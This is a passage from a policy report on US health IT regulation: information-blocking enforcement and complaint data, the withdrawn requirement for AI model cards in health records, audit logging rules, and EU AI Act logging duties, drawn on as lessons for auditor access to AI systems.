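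| February 2026 | ONC announces that it has begun sending notices of nonconformity to vendors |

Mondaq's *The Wait Is Over* (2026) and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) give most of these dates. Vendors that broke the ban could not be fined for the first 29 months after it took effect, and providers faced no penalty for more than three years.

Providers still don't pay fines for information blocking. *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that if OIG finds that a doctor blocked information, the doctor loses "meaningful EHR user" status for that period, and some Medicare pay with it. ONC also publishes the provider's name and address and describes what the provider did.

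In February 2026 Thomas Keane, who leads ONC, said that the government had taken no enforcement action since the Cures Act passed, according to Spencer Fane's *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon* (2026). ONC had withdrawn about 100 certificates by 2019, but for other reasons and before the ban on information blocking took effect. Healthcare Dive (2026) called the new notices the first potential enforcement action in nearly a decade.

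The consultancy Leavitt Partners (2025) attributed the limited enforcement to few complaints, weak penalties, and scarce resources at OIG and CMS. Resources probably were a constraint, because OIG has to examine the facts of each practice and consider ten exceptions. HHS seems to have agreed, since in September 2025 it promised more resources for investigations.

The lack of fines may reflect how long cases take rather than neglect by OIG. The NextGen certification case took almost five years from the nurses' lawsuit to the settlement. An information blocking case that began on the first day fines were available and took as long would end in 2028. But delay favours the vendor, because a company that needs a connection may go out of business while it waits.

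### Who complains, and about whom

Anyone can report suspected information blocking through an ONC website. When ONC first published figures, it had received 299 submissions, of which 274 looked like possible claims (ONC's *Information Blocking Claims*). The total has since risen about ninefold, and most of the increase is recent.

| Count up to | Possible claims | New claims per month since the previous count |
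|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | 856 | 27 (since April 2021) |
| 31 August 2025 | 1,336 | 23 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,792 | 65 |
| October 2026 | 2,450 | More than 100 |

The first three totals come from ONC's *Perspectives on Information Blocking* (2024), Healy and Weaver's *IB Claims and ONC Direct Review* (2025), and ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026). Reynolds gives the latest total.

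The pace of complaints nearly tripled after HHS announced its new priority in September 2025, probably because people who had seen no point in complaining now thought someone might act. Vendors and hospitals are unlikely to have become three times as obstructive within a few months.

Complaints from health technology companies support this explanation. The companies had made 68 claims by August 2025, more than four years after the ban took effect. Seven months later, they had made 123. Claims from patients rose by a smaller percentage over the same period, from 785 to 1,096.

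ONC published a full breakdown of claims by category for the end of March 2026. A claim can fall into more than one category, so the category counts add up to more than the total of 1,792 claims.

| Who complained | Claims | Whom they accused | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1,096 | Healthcare provider | 1,407 |
| Someone acting for a patient | 242 | Certified vendor | 293 |
| Healthcare provider | 216 | Unknown | 54 |
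| Unknown | 129 | Someone the ban does not cover | 50 |
| Health technology company | 123 | Developer without certified products | 36 |
| Attorney | 110 | Network or exchange | 19 |
| Network or exchange | 7 | | |

ONC warns that each claim is only an allegation, counted whether or not anyone has started to investigate it. ONC's analysts assign the categories based on what the complainant wrote.

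Providers draw almost five times as many information-blocking complaints as vendors, but this ratio is not a reliable measure of how often each blocks information. Most complaints come from patients, who deal with hospitals and doctors. If an app can't get a patient's records because the vendor is slow to register it, the patient may well blame the hospital. Health information exchanges, which deal with both vendors and hospitals, accuse vendors more often than they accuse hospitals.

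The organisations best placed to notice a vendor's conduct seldom report it. Healy and Weaver cite surveys in which 92% of exchanges and 97% of hospitals said they never or rarely report possible blocking to HHS. They suggest that some fear retaliation. The law exempts information that could identify a complainant from mandatory disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, but a vendor that has refused a particular connection to only one company can easily guess who complained.

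An auditor who depends on an AI developer for continued access would have a similar reason not to complain. A regulator that waits for complaints and makes no checks of its own will therefore hear least from the best-informed people.

### From notice to termination

In 2014 ONC could not easily decertify a vendor over its prices or refusals. The Cures Act changed this by making the vendor's conduct a condition of certification, so ONC can now act against a product's certification even if the product passes every technical test.

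The process has several steps, which Healy and Weaver and Healthcare Dive describe:

1. ONC opens a "direct review" if it has a reasonable belief that a vendor has broken a condition of certification.
2. ONC sends the vendor a notice of nonconformity.
3. The vendor replies, and can argue that it is following the rules.
4. If the vendor is breaking the rules, ONC works with it on a corrective action plan.
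5. If the vendor neglects the plan, ONC can terminate the certificate. It can also bar the vendor from certifying any product.

The notices ONC began sending in 2026 concern both possible information blocking and failures to follow the API rules, according to The Sequoia Project's *Industry Readiness for Information Blocking Enforcement*. The API violations should be easier to prove, because an inspector can see whether a vendor has published its fees or taken longer than ten business days to verify a developer. To prove information blocking, the government must also show what the vendor knew or should have known and address any exception the vendor claims.

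ONC cannot impose fines itself, but it can refer a vendor to OIG. Keane pointed out at the 2026 HIMSS conference that the law does not define what counts as one instance of information blocking. "So, in theory, the penalties could be quite large," he said. Suppose a vendor uses one unlawful contract to turn away forty app developers. If OIG treats the contract as one violation, the maximum fine is $1 million, but if it treats each refusal as a violation, the maximum is $40 million. This uncertainty might deter cautious vendors, but it also gives vendors grounds to dispute a fine.

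### Why a dominant vendor is hard to punish

Terminating a vendor's certification is the most severe step ONC can take, but much of the harm would fall on hospitals, which need certified software to avoid a cut in their Medicare payments. Keane said ONC was working with CMS to ensure that CMS would withhold money from the customers of a vendor that lost its certification. The threat is supposed to work because hospitals would leave the vendor or press it to comply.

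Hospitals might replace a small vendor to avoid the penalty, but they probably wouldn't replace Epic, which serves more than half of the country's acute care beds. At the fiscal 2026 rate increase, a hospital group that receives $500 million a year at Medicare's inpatient rates would lose about $10 million a year, unless CMS excused it. Replacing Epic would cost a large group at least hundreds of millions of dollars, so the group could pay the penalty for twenty years or more before switching saved it money.

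This estimate leaves out some costs. The group's doctors could also lose Medicare pay, and some state programmes require or encourage certified software. Epic would anger its existing customers and find it harder to win new ones. Still, for some years the hospitals would bear the cost of Epic's misconduct while continuing to buy its software. A large vendor knows that a government that wanted to avoid this outcome would hesitate to terminate its certificate.

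Fines avoid much of this problem because the vendor pays them and its customers keep their certified software. But a single $1 million fine would mean little to the largest companies, so the deterrent depends on how OIG counts violations. A corrective action plan could achieve more if ONC required an independent examiner, as the government did in its fraud settlement with eClinicalWorks.

Any regulator that wants to give auditors access to AI systems should therefore have, from the start, a penalty it can use against the largest developers without cutting off their customers. The information blocking ban applied to health record vendors for more than two years before anyone could fine them.

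### Whether blocking declined without fines

The best evidence on vendors comes from a national survey of regional, state and local health information exchanges. ONC runs it with the University of California, San Francisco, and Civitas Networks for Health, the exchanges' membership organisation. In 2019, 89 of the 106 eligible exchanges replied (84%), as did 76 of 90 in 2023 (84%) and 77 of 87 in 2025 (89%). A few skipped the questions on blocking.

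| Exchanges that said vendors sometimes or routinely did this | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any possible information blocking | 91% | 72% | 62% |
| Unreasonable prices or fees | 81% | 60% | 59% |
| Artificial barriers | 65% | 49% | 40% |
| Contract language that discouraged exchange | 51% | 43% | 30% |
| Refusal to exchange information | 52% | 32% | 27% |

By ONC's counts, 49 of the 68 exchanges that answered (72%) reported blocking by a vendor. Reports of blocking by hospitals fell much less, from 58% in 2019 to 49% in 2025. Hospitals now refuse outright less often, but in 2025 exchanges more often complained that hospitals used affiliations, such as shared ownership, to avoid sharing records.

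These response rates are high, so the exchanges that didn't reply can't have distorted the results much. A bigger concern is that there were 19 fewer eligible exchanges in 2025 than in 2019. If those that closed or merged had the most trouble with vendors, the survey would show an improvement even if no vendor had changed. That alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 29 percentage points. The answers are also perceptions, which no investigator has tested against the legal definition.

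Most of the decline came before the government could fine anyone. The 2023 survey closed in July, about two months before fines became available, and by then reports of blocking by vendors had dropped by 19 points. They fell by another ten points over the next two years, when fines were possible but OIG had announced none. Some vendors may have changed their conduct because they expected to be fined eventually, and others because their lawyers told them that blocking was now illegal.

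The ban coincided with other changes. Vendors had to deliver the standard API by the end of 2022, and technology and exchange networks were developing anyway. Neither this survey nor ONC's survey of hospitals has a comparison group. Researchers estimating the effect of the HITECH payments could compare eligible hospitals with ineligible ones. Developers without certified products might provide a similar comparison here, since the ban mostly does not cover them.

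The details offer some support for crediting the ban. Restrictive contract language declined by two fifths, and refusals by almost half. Better technology could explain why exchanges met fewer technical barriers, but it gives vendors no obvious reason to rewrite their contracts. Vendors also seem to have changed most where the rule was clearest. Complaints about prices fell by the smallest proportion and have hardly changed since 2023. The exceptions leave vendors the most freedom on price, because a vendor can charge whatever the other side agrees to pay.

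ONC also concludes that a smaller group of vendors now does the blocking. Among exchanges that reported any blocking by vendors, the share that said more than a few vendors did it fell from 55% to 27%. But the survey doesn't count the patients affected, and in a market this concentrated, "a few" vendors could hold most of the country's records.

About three in ten of the same exchanges said that the blocking was routine, a proportion that has barely changed since 2019. But fewer exchanges now report any blocking, so the share of all exchanges that face routine blocking from vendors has fallen from roughly 27% to 19%. This is an improvement, although ONC presents the steady proportion as a lack of progress. The vendors that still block routinely have had years to adjust to the ban, so further guidance is unlikely to change their behaviour.

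Hospitals report much less blocking than exchanges do. ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026) uses the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey, which first included questions about blocking in 2021, the year the ban took effect.

| Hospitals that perceived possible blocking by | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 42% | 32% | 27% | 19% |
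| Other healthcare providers | 36% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Certified vendors | 17% | 22% | 12% | 9% |

The two surveys probably differ in large part because a hospital mostly deals with its own vendor, which has reason to keep it satisfied, whereas an exchange has to connect to many vendors that don't depend on its business. Hospitals may also use the term "blocking" more narrowly. In 2025, 22% of hospitals said vendors at least sometimes used prices to discourage information exchange, but only 9% said vendors engaged in possible information blocking. ONC left out hospitals that answered "don't know" to a question, which may account for some of the gap.

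Complaints about other providers fell steeply between 2021 and 2022. ONC's *Updated Insights on Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking* gives three likely explanations for the drop, and only one is that providers changed their practices in response to the rules. There is no survey of hospitals from before 2021, so it is hard to tell whether 2021 was a typical year.

Hospitals' engagement in information exchange has more than tripled, according to ONC's *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (2026). Medicare's requirements and the growth of national networks also encouraged exchange, so the ban on information blocking doesn't account for all of the increase. Blocking can continue even as exchange grows, because a vendor can send records freely between hospitals and still shut out a company that competes with one of its products.

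The survey of exchanges closed in July 2025, so it can't show whether the September 2025 promise of tougher enforcement or the 2026 notices had any effect. In October 2026, as Vaidya reported, HHS postponed its decisions on information blocking, so vendors that receive a notice can still use the exceptions HHS had proposed to narrow.

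## The AI model card that was required and then withdrawn

ONC's certification programme also covered some of the AI that hospitals run inside their health record systems. In its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, ONC required vendors of certified software to describe their predictive tools to the people who use them. From January 2025, vendors had to provide 31 pieces of information about each tool, which ONC called source attributes. Most people called the full set a model card. HHS proposed withdrawing the requirement less than a year after it took effect, and it ends on 28 December 2026.

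### Which tools needed a card

ONC calls these tools "predictive decision support interventions". They support decisions by producing outputs such as predictions, classifications or recommendations, using relationships that a model has learned from "training or example data". One example is a model that has learned from past patients which new ones are likely to deteriorate. The term does not cover a reminder that a patient with diabetes is due for an eye test, because a person wrote that rule from a medical guideline.

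The definition covered everything from simple risk calculators to large language models, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Analysis* (2023), and it applied regardless of a tool's risk. Models that predict missed appointments needed a card, as did models that predict sepsis. Even appointment models can do harm. The University of California San Francisco found that one led to more double-booking of poor and marginalised patients, according to a comment letter to HHS from the California Department of Justice (2026).

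Vendors and hospitals disagreed about the idea from the start. Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft rule, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The American Hospital Association supported comments in favour of "reasonable algorithmic transparency".

### What vendors had to disclose, and to whom

The card had to be written in plain language and accessible to users from inside the software. It covered who built and funded the tool, its purpose, its training data, how well it performed, and how the vendor would maintain it.

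Vendors also had to analyse the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, reduce the risks they found, and set rules for governing the tools and their data. HIMSS lists eight properties that the analysis had to cover: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy.

Under the rule, hospital staff who used the software could see the model card. Anyone could read a summary of the vendor's risk management at a public link, and ONC could demand the detailed documents behind it. The rule gave patients and outside researchers no right to see the card, and it gave nobody a right to examine the model.

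Vendors had to fill in cards only for tools they supplied as part of their own products. If a hospital bought a sepsis model from a start-up or built one itself, the record software had to let authorised users enter the information, but ONC could not make the start-up provide it. ONC had also proposed that the software warn users when information about another company's tool was missing. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* notes that ONC dropped this proposal. A user could therefore find a card missing without being told why.

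### A sepsis alert and its card

Sepsis is an extreme and often fatal reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Suppose a vendor offers an alert for it, and a small rural hospital is deciding whether to switch the alert on. The card might read as follows, with invented details:

| Subject | Entry on the card |
|---|---|
| Origin | The vendor developed and funded the tool |
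| Output and purpose | Estimates each adult patient's risk of sepsis in the next six hours, so that a nurse can check those at high risk |
| Unsuitable uses | Children, intensive care, or use in place of a diagnosis |
| Training data | 400,000 stays at three city teaching hospitals; the model uses age but not race |
| Performance in the vendor's test | Among patients of whom 6% developed sepsis, it flagged 80% of those who did and 10% of those who did not |
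| Fairness in the vendor's test | Similar results for men and women |
| Validation on outside data | Not available |
| Maintenance | The vendor checks performance once a year |

From this, the hospital can learn that the model was trained on patients unlike its own and that there are no results from anywhere else. The hospital can also estimate how many false alarms to expect. In the vendor's test, 60 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, and the alert flagged 48 of them and 94 of the 940 who did not. About one alert in three was correct. If only 20 of every 1,000 patients at the rural hospital develop sepsis, the same alert would flag 16 of them and 98 of the other 980. Only about one alert in seven would be correct, and nurses might start to ignore the alerts.

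This calculation assumes the alert works as well on rural patients as it did in the test, which the card can't establish. The rural patients may be older, or their nurses may record vital signs less often. The 80% figure could also make the tool look better than it is. If the vendor counted alerts that came after a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, the figure includes some patients whose sepsis the staff had already recognised. To find out how well the alert works on its own patients, the hospital would have to run it silently for a few months and compare its warnings with what happened to them.

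Vendors had to report results from outside data, or from the hospital's own patients, only when such results were available, so the missing validation would not have broken the rule. A vendor that never sought an independent test could leave the most informative entries empty. An empty entry is still a useful warning to a careful buyer, but the rule gave vendors little reason to fill it.

### How much anyone used the cards

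When HHS proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025, it said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or to test one on local patients.

This is limited evidence that the cards went unread, because a hospital committee that reads a card before approving a tool has no reason to announce it. HHS cited no survey of hospitals or usage data from vendors. It also cited no check of whether the cards were complete or accurate, so if few people read them, poor quality might be part of the reason. According to HIMSS, vendors had to include these tools in their annual real-world testing, but HHS published its proposal on 29 December 2025, before any vendor could have reported on a full year.

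HHS had an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents vendors, saying that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the model cards. The cards were less than four months old at the time, and the association's members wanted the requirement removed. The claim is still plausible, because a nurse who gets a sepsis alert needs to attend to the patient rather than read a description of the training data.

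There are some signs of demand from hospitals. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, has introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, according to the California Department of Justice. In a March 2025 survey by the coalition, about 90% of the more than 150 members who responded rated transparency about AI as important. But people who join such a coalition are likely to value transparency, and their answers don't show whether they would read the cards.

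### ONC's case for withdrawal

Low use was one of several reasons. HTI-1 had forecast that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, saving up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone. HHS now said it understood that these benefits were not appearing. One year is too short to test a ten-year forecast, but the forecast was probably too optimistic from the start. If a model card shows a hospital that its vendor's sepsis alert is mediocre, the hospital can switch the alert off, but it can't always buy a better one that works inside the same health record system.

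Vendors also complained that the rule bound companies with certified software but not technology companies selling similar tools without a certificate. The EHR Association called this "simply unacceptable", and HHS acknowledged that it lacked the power to treat similar products alike. This was the vendors' best argument, because the rule burdened some sellers and not their competitors. It is an equally good argument for extending the duty to everyone, though only Congress could have given ONC the power to do that.

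HHS expects HTI-5 to save $108.1 million a year, according to Pennic, but that figure covers all the changes in the rule, so the cost of the model cards alone is hard to judge. Vendors had to build screens that showed the information to clinicians and keep every entry up to date, which would have cost more than writing a document once. Vendors told HHS that this burden held back innovation.

Politics also contributed to the withdrawal, and would have put the cards at risk even if hospitals had been reading them closely. HTI-1 had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, on racial equity and on AI safety. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and told agencies to review actions taken under the AI order. HHS said it was withdrawing the cards partly to comply with this instruction, although it noted that ONC had first proposed them in April 2023, more than six months before Biden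 signed the AI order.

In the final rule, ONC added that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. This account of ONC's reasons comes from Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article in a newsletter on AI in health care.

The withdrawal also seems to remove requirements older than HTI-1. Before HTI-1, ONC already required vendors to give the source, developer, funding and date of ordinary guideline-based advice. HTI-1 moved those items into the same part of the regulation as the items it added, and HTI-5 removes all of that part.

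### The objections

A large majority of commenters on the cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that ONC had looked for the wrong readers, because the people who needed the cards were the hospital procurement, governance and safety teams that decide whether to buy a tool, where to use it and when to turn it off. A committee might read a card once a year and still protect thousands of patients, so how often clinicians open cards at the bedside is a poor measure of the cards' value.

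California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made the most detailed case against the withdrawal in the February 2026 comment letter. His office had begun asking hospitals about their algorithms in 2022. Many said that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they generally could not see how the vendor had built it. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias. Because the inquiry began before the cards existed, it is good evidence that hospitals lacked the information but does not show whether the cards supplied it well.

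Bonta responded to the complaint that clinicians could not use the cards by saying that ONC should improve them. HHS had taken this approach elsewhere in the same regulation. Vendors had complained that their software had to support predictive tools using any item on ONC's standard data list, even telephone numbers, and HHS proposed to shorten the list of items. It could similarly have dropped the bedside screens and kept a document for buyers, which would have removed much of the cost while still serving the readers the commenters had in mind.

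ONC's reliance on other regulators is the least convincing part of its case. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review. The discrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability. A hospital can't easily do that for a model it bought unless the vendor discloses what goes into it, and the card included this information. Removing the card therefore makes the discrimination rule harder to follow.

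ONC dropped the model cards. It kept the privacy and security criteria, partly because small hospitals have little bargaining power. Gayed defends the difference by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security themselves, whereas how a vendor explains its AI is a design choice best left to the market. But a small hospital can't easily verify a model's training data either, and it has no more bargaining power when asking about AI than about encryption.

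Hospitals that want the information after 28 December will have to negotiate for it. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, reports that Epic has promised to keep providing such documents voluntarily, but gives no source. Epic could change its mind, and Yesil mentions no such promise from smaller vendors. ONC argued reasonably against putting the cards in front of busy clinicians, but its case for letting vendors withhold the information from buyers was weak.

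### Disclosure is not access

A model card is a disclosure written by the vendor, which also chooses the test data and decides how to describe the results. The vendor also wrote the more detailed risk documents that ONC could demand. Auditor access would let someone else check the vendor's claims, for example by running the model on new cases or comparing its past predictions with what happened.

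A model card can be wrong because the vendor is mistaken about its product or because the vendor is dishonest. Bonta's letter mentions a Texas settlement with a health AI company over false claims about its products. The vendors that rigged their certification tests had also stated in writing that their software met the criteria. A card from such a vendor could leave a hospital worse off than no card, because the hospital might stop asking questions.

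Researchers found the best-known faults in health algorithms through access to data. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a tool that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The tool treated high past spending as a sign of medical need. Black patients often had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the tool gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. An accurate model card would have stated that the tool predicted costs, which might have alerted a careful reader to the danger. But the researchers needed real patients' scores and health records to show that the tool disadvantaged Black patients, and by how much.

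Sepsis alerts have a similar history. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of a widely used proprietary sepsis model on hospital patients. Epic overhauled its sepsis algorithm the following year, after criticism of the algorithm's faulty alarms. Both events came before ONC required any model cards.

Records of an AI system's decisions can show things that its developer might not disclose or even know. In a six-state Medicare pilot, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and published a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. That means the clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. This doesn't prove that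 the AI was wrong each time, since a cautious system might pass every doubtful case to a person. But the figure, which comes from government records rather than a vendor's description, gives an outsider a specific question to pursue.

Disclosure still makes access more useful. If the rural hospital's own trial shows that the sepsis alert catches 55% of cases, the hospital can challenge the 80% claimed on the card and perhaps has grounds for a refund. Without the card, the vendor could say it never promised more. The entries on training data and unsuitable uses would also help an auditor decide which patients to test first.

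Hospitals are unusually well placed to check such claims because they hold records of what happened to their patients. Outside readers of an AI company's system card, the equivalent document for a general-purpose model, usually have no such records. To check the company's claims, they need to run tests on the model or see logs of what it did.

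## Audit logs in health records and in AI systems

Federal rules require American hospitals to log what their staff do in patients' records. These rules are older and more detailed than anything that yet applies to AI. Hospitals, researchers, lawyers and patients have all tried to use the logs, with mixed success.

### What a health record log contains

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in any system that holds patient data, but it does not list what a log entry must contain. According to Accountable's *Audit Logging Best Practices for Hospitals*, hospitals must also review these logs regularly. Hospitals must keep compliance documents for six years under HIPAA, and most keep their logs for the same period.

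ONC's certification criteria supply the missing detail. Criterion 170.315(d)(2) covers the full log, (d)(10) is a shorter version that suits products such as those certified only for their APIs, and (d)(3) covers the reports that staff can draw from the log. All three rely on E2147-18, a specification from the standards organisation ASTM. An entry might look like this, with invented details:

```
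time:       2026-11-03 14:22:07
user:       nurse, ID 50817
patient:    123
action:     change
data:       medication list
original:   link to the list as it stood before the change
```

The clock must follow a recognised time standard, so that investigators can put entries from different computers in order. The actions include adding, deleting, changing, searching, printing and copying. The log must also show changes to a user's privileges, such as a new account or role. ONC wants the entries to support "the forensic reconstruction of the sequence of changes to a patient's chart". According to ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance*, a "user" can be a software program or a member of staff, so in principle the log already covers an AI agent that works inside a health record. But if the agent logs in with a doctor's password, as Real Time's bots did with accounts from nursing homes,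 the entries will carry the doctor's name.

ONC's *Auditing actions on health information* (2024) describes four rules that protect the audit log. Logging must be on by default, and only a limited set of users may be able to turn it off. The software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete entries. It must also be able to detect whether anyone has altered the log, because a technician with direct access to the database might bypass the software.

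A vendor can detect changes to a log with a hash, a short string calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The federal regulation on hashing, in the eCFR, calls for an algorithm at least as strong as the SHA-2 family. If each entry's hash also depends on the previous hash, then after someone changes an old entry, the recorded hashes from that entry onward no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate those hashes, so a careful hospital would keep copies of recent ones somewhere else.

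The certification requirements have gaps. The log must show that a doctor opened the medication list, but it need not identify the drugs on it. It must also record copying done through the record software, but not copying done through Windows, which happens outside the product. ASTM's specification also called for recording how long each access lasted, but ONC dropped this item.

Since September 2017, ONC has accepted a vendor's own declaration for some certification criteria, including the (d)(10) audit log. Nobody outside the vendor has to test the log before certification, so logs as faulty as those of eClinicalWorks could still pass.

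### What researchers and lawyers found

Hospitals first used audit logs to catch staff who looked at records without a good reason. Researchers later realised that the time stamps could show how doctors spend their day, at far lower cost than having observers follow and time them.

ONC specifies what vendors must record but not the format. *Characterizing physician EHR use with vendor derived data* cites a review of 85 studies, which found that vendors' definitions varied widely and that there was too little information about them. Only nine of the studies had checked their results by watching people work.

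Suppose a doctor reads a long note for a minute without touching the mouse. If one product stops counting after ten seconds of inactivity and another after two minutes, the first would report ten seconds of reading and the second a full minute. *Comparative EHR metrics insights into physician usage efficiency* lists these time-outs among the definitions that vendors need to refine, along with work outside scheduled hours and the distinction between prescriptions and other orders. In the comparison it describes, researchers found no significant difference between vendors in doctors' total time after adjusting for other factors. Total time may therefore be fairly safe to compare across vendors, but narrower measures are riskier.

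Lawyers in malpractice cases want the log because it can show that a doctor rewrote a note after the patient died, or never opened the test result that should have prompted treatment. The printed record shows only the current version of a note. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to produce the log for a patient's stay after surgery.

A lawyer seeking audit logs first has to know which records to request. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, has a model request that covers audit trails, changed values, alerts, deletions and disclosures, as well as several kinds of report that ASTM defines. The list is long partly because hospitals and vendors use different names for overlapping records. A lawyer who makes a narrow request may also receive only part of the log, because certified software can produce a report that leaves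 out some of its fields.

A log entry showing that a doctor opened a test result does not prove that the doctor read it. A missing entry is also ambiguous, since a colleague may have read the result aloud to the doctor. Logs are better evidence of what happened inside the software than of what anyone knew or intended.

### The report that patients never got

Patients have never had a general right to see who opened their records. HIPAA lets them ask for a list of disclosures to outsiders, but that list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and a hospital's operations, which make up the great majority of disclosures. The HITECH Act of 2009 required HHS to end this exemption for disclosures made through an electronic health record.

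HHS went further in its proposed rule of May 2011, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Accounting of Disclosures*, which would have let patients request an "access report" covering the previous three years, including access by the hospital's own staff. The report would name each person who opened the record and give the date and time. If the system recorded those details, it would also show what data they saw and what they did with it. Hospitals would have 30 days to respond, and the first report in any 12 months would be free. HHS reasoned that the burden was acceptable because the Security Rule already required hospitals to log this activity.

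Hospitals and vendors objected strongly, pointing out that a large hospital kept patient data in many separate systems, each with its own log, and that nobody had built software to combine the logs. The reports would also be hard to read. If forty employees each opened fifty items during one patient's stay, the report would run to 2,000 lines, nearly all routine. Hospitals feared that angry patients might track down nurses and clerks by name. They added that few patients had ever requested the existing list of disclosures, and that Congress had asked for a list of disclosures to outsiders, not of internal use.

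The objection about separate systems was the strongest, because it undermined HHS's estimate of the burden. Low demand was a weak objection, since the existing list left out most of what a patient might want to know. The concern about names was reasonable, but a hospital could have addressed it by giving job titles instead, or by answering a narrower question, such as whether a patient's former husband had opened the record.

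In late 2013 an advisory committee to ONC recommended dropping the access report and starting with disclosures outside the organisation. In December 2018 HHS announced that it intended to withdraw its proposal, and asked for new ideas on how to carry out Congress's instruction from nine years earlier. HHS had assumed that a log designed for security staff would also serve patients. Requiring a readable report would have been easier while vendors were still designing their systems.

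### How the audit criteria survived HTI-5

ONC nearly removed the certification criteria themselves. Its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed (d)(2), (d)(3) and (d)(10) for removal as soon as the final rule took effect. HIPAA would still have required hospitals to keep logs, but no federal rule would have specified which fields vendors had to record. Franco and Pitman (2026) advised in *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy* that buyers would have to write the missing requirements into their contracts.

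According to Gayed, the three audit criteria remain in force because HHS kept the whole privacy and security group, which most commenters had opposed removing.

HIPAA would have been a poor substitute for the audit criteria. HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025 but has delayed it until at least July 2027. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) criticizes parts of the proposal for requiring companies to follow "prevailing" or "current" standards without naming any. The audit criteria, by contrast, name a particular edition of ASTM's specification, so vendors know which fields to include.

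### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and some police work, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | What the article requires |
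|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give a competent authority access to those logs after a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its own control for at least six months, monitor the system and cooperate with authorities |

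Article 12 describes the purpose of the log more than its contents. The logged events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that matches faces from a camera against a database. For these systems, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

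No such list exists for a bank's credit scoring system. Its provider could log every input and score, or only errors and version changes, and argue that either was appropriate. Article 12 also contains nothing like ONC's rules on altering entries, although the Act has separate, more general cybersecurity requirements.

The six-month minimum is short, given that harm from software often comes to light slowly. The nurses who exposed NextGen sued more than five years after the company obtained its certificate. Under a six-month policy, logs from the time of certification would have been deleted years earlier. A rejected job applicant might also need more than six months to find out that software had a part in the decision. Other European or national laws can change the period, and a provider may need to keep logs longer if the system's purpose requires it.

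Article 21 gives access to authorities, not to independent researchers or the people a system has assessed. It also covers only the logs that a provider controls. If a company runs a provider's model on its own computers, the company may hold all the records of use. If it reaches the model over the internet, the company and the provider may each hold part of them. An authority may then have to make two requests and match the entries in the two logs, which will be difficult unless both share an identifier for each task.

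### Duties before standards

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, 2 August 2028.

A lack of standards was one reason for the delay. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the Act, including one on logging. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. Their draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. An international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers only AI system logging and reached the formal voting stage in 2025. A provider that follows a European standard will be legally presumed to comply only after the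 Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.

Health software vendors had used FHIR for years before ONC made it compulsory, so regulators could adopt a format that worked. The EU, by contrast, wrote the logging duty for AI systems first and then asked committees to work out what it meant. The delay gives the committees time to do this, but it also leaves providers free to build systems whose logs nobody else can read. A common format matters most to an authority that has to compare many providers. Researchers have had a similar problem comparing hospitals that use different vendors.

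### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest known dispute over access to AI logs arose from a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training the models behind ChatGPT on their articles without permission. They wanted users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI had accused the Times of using manipulative prompts to obtain copied passages, so the behaviour of ordinary users mattered to both sides.

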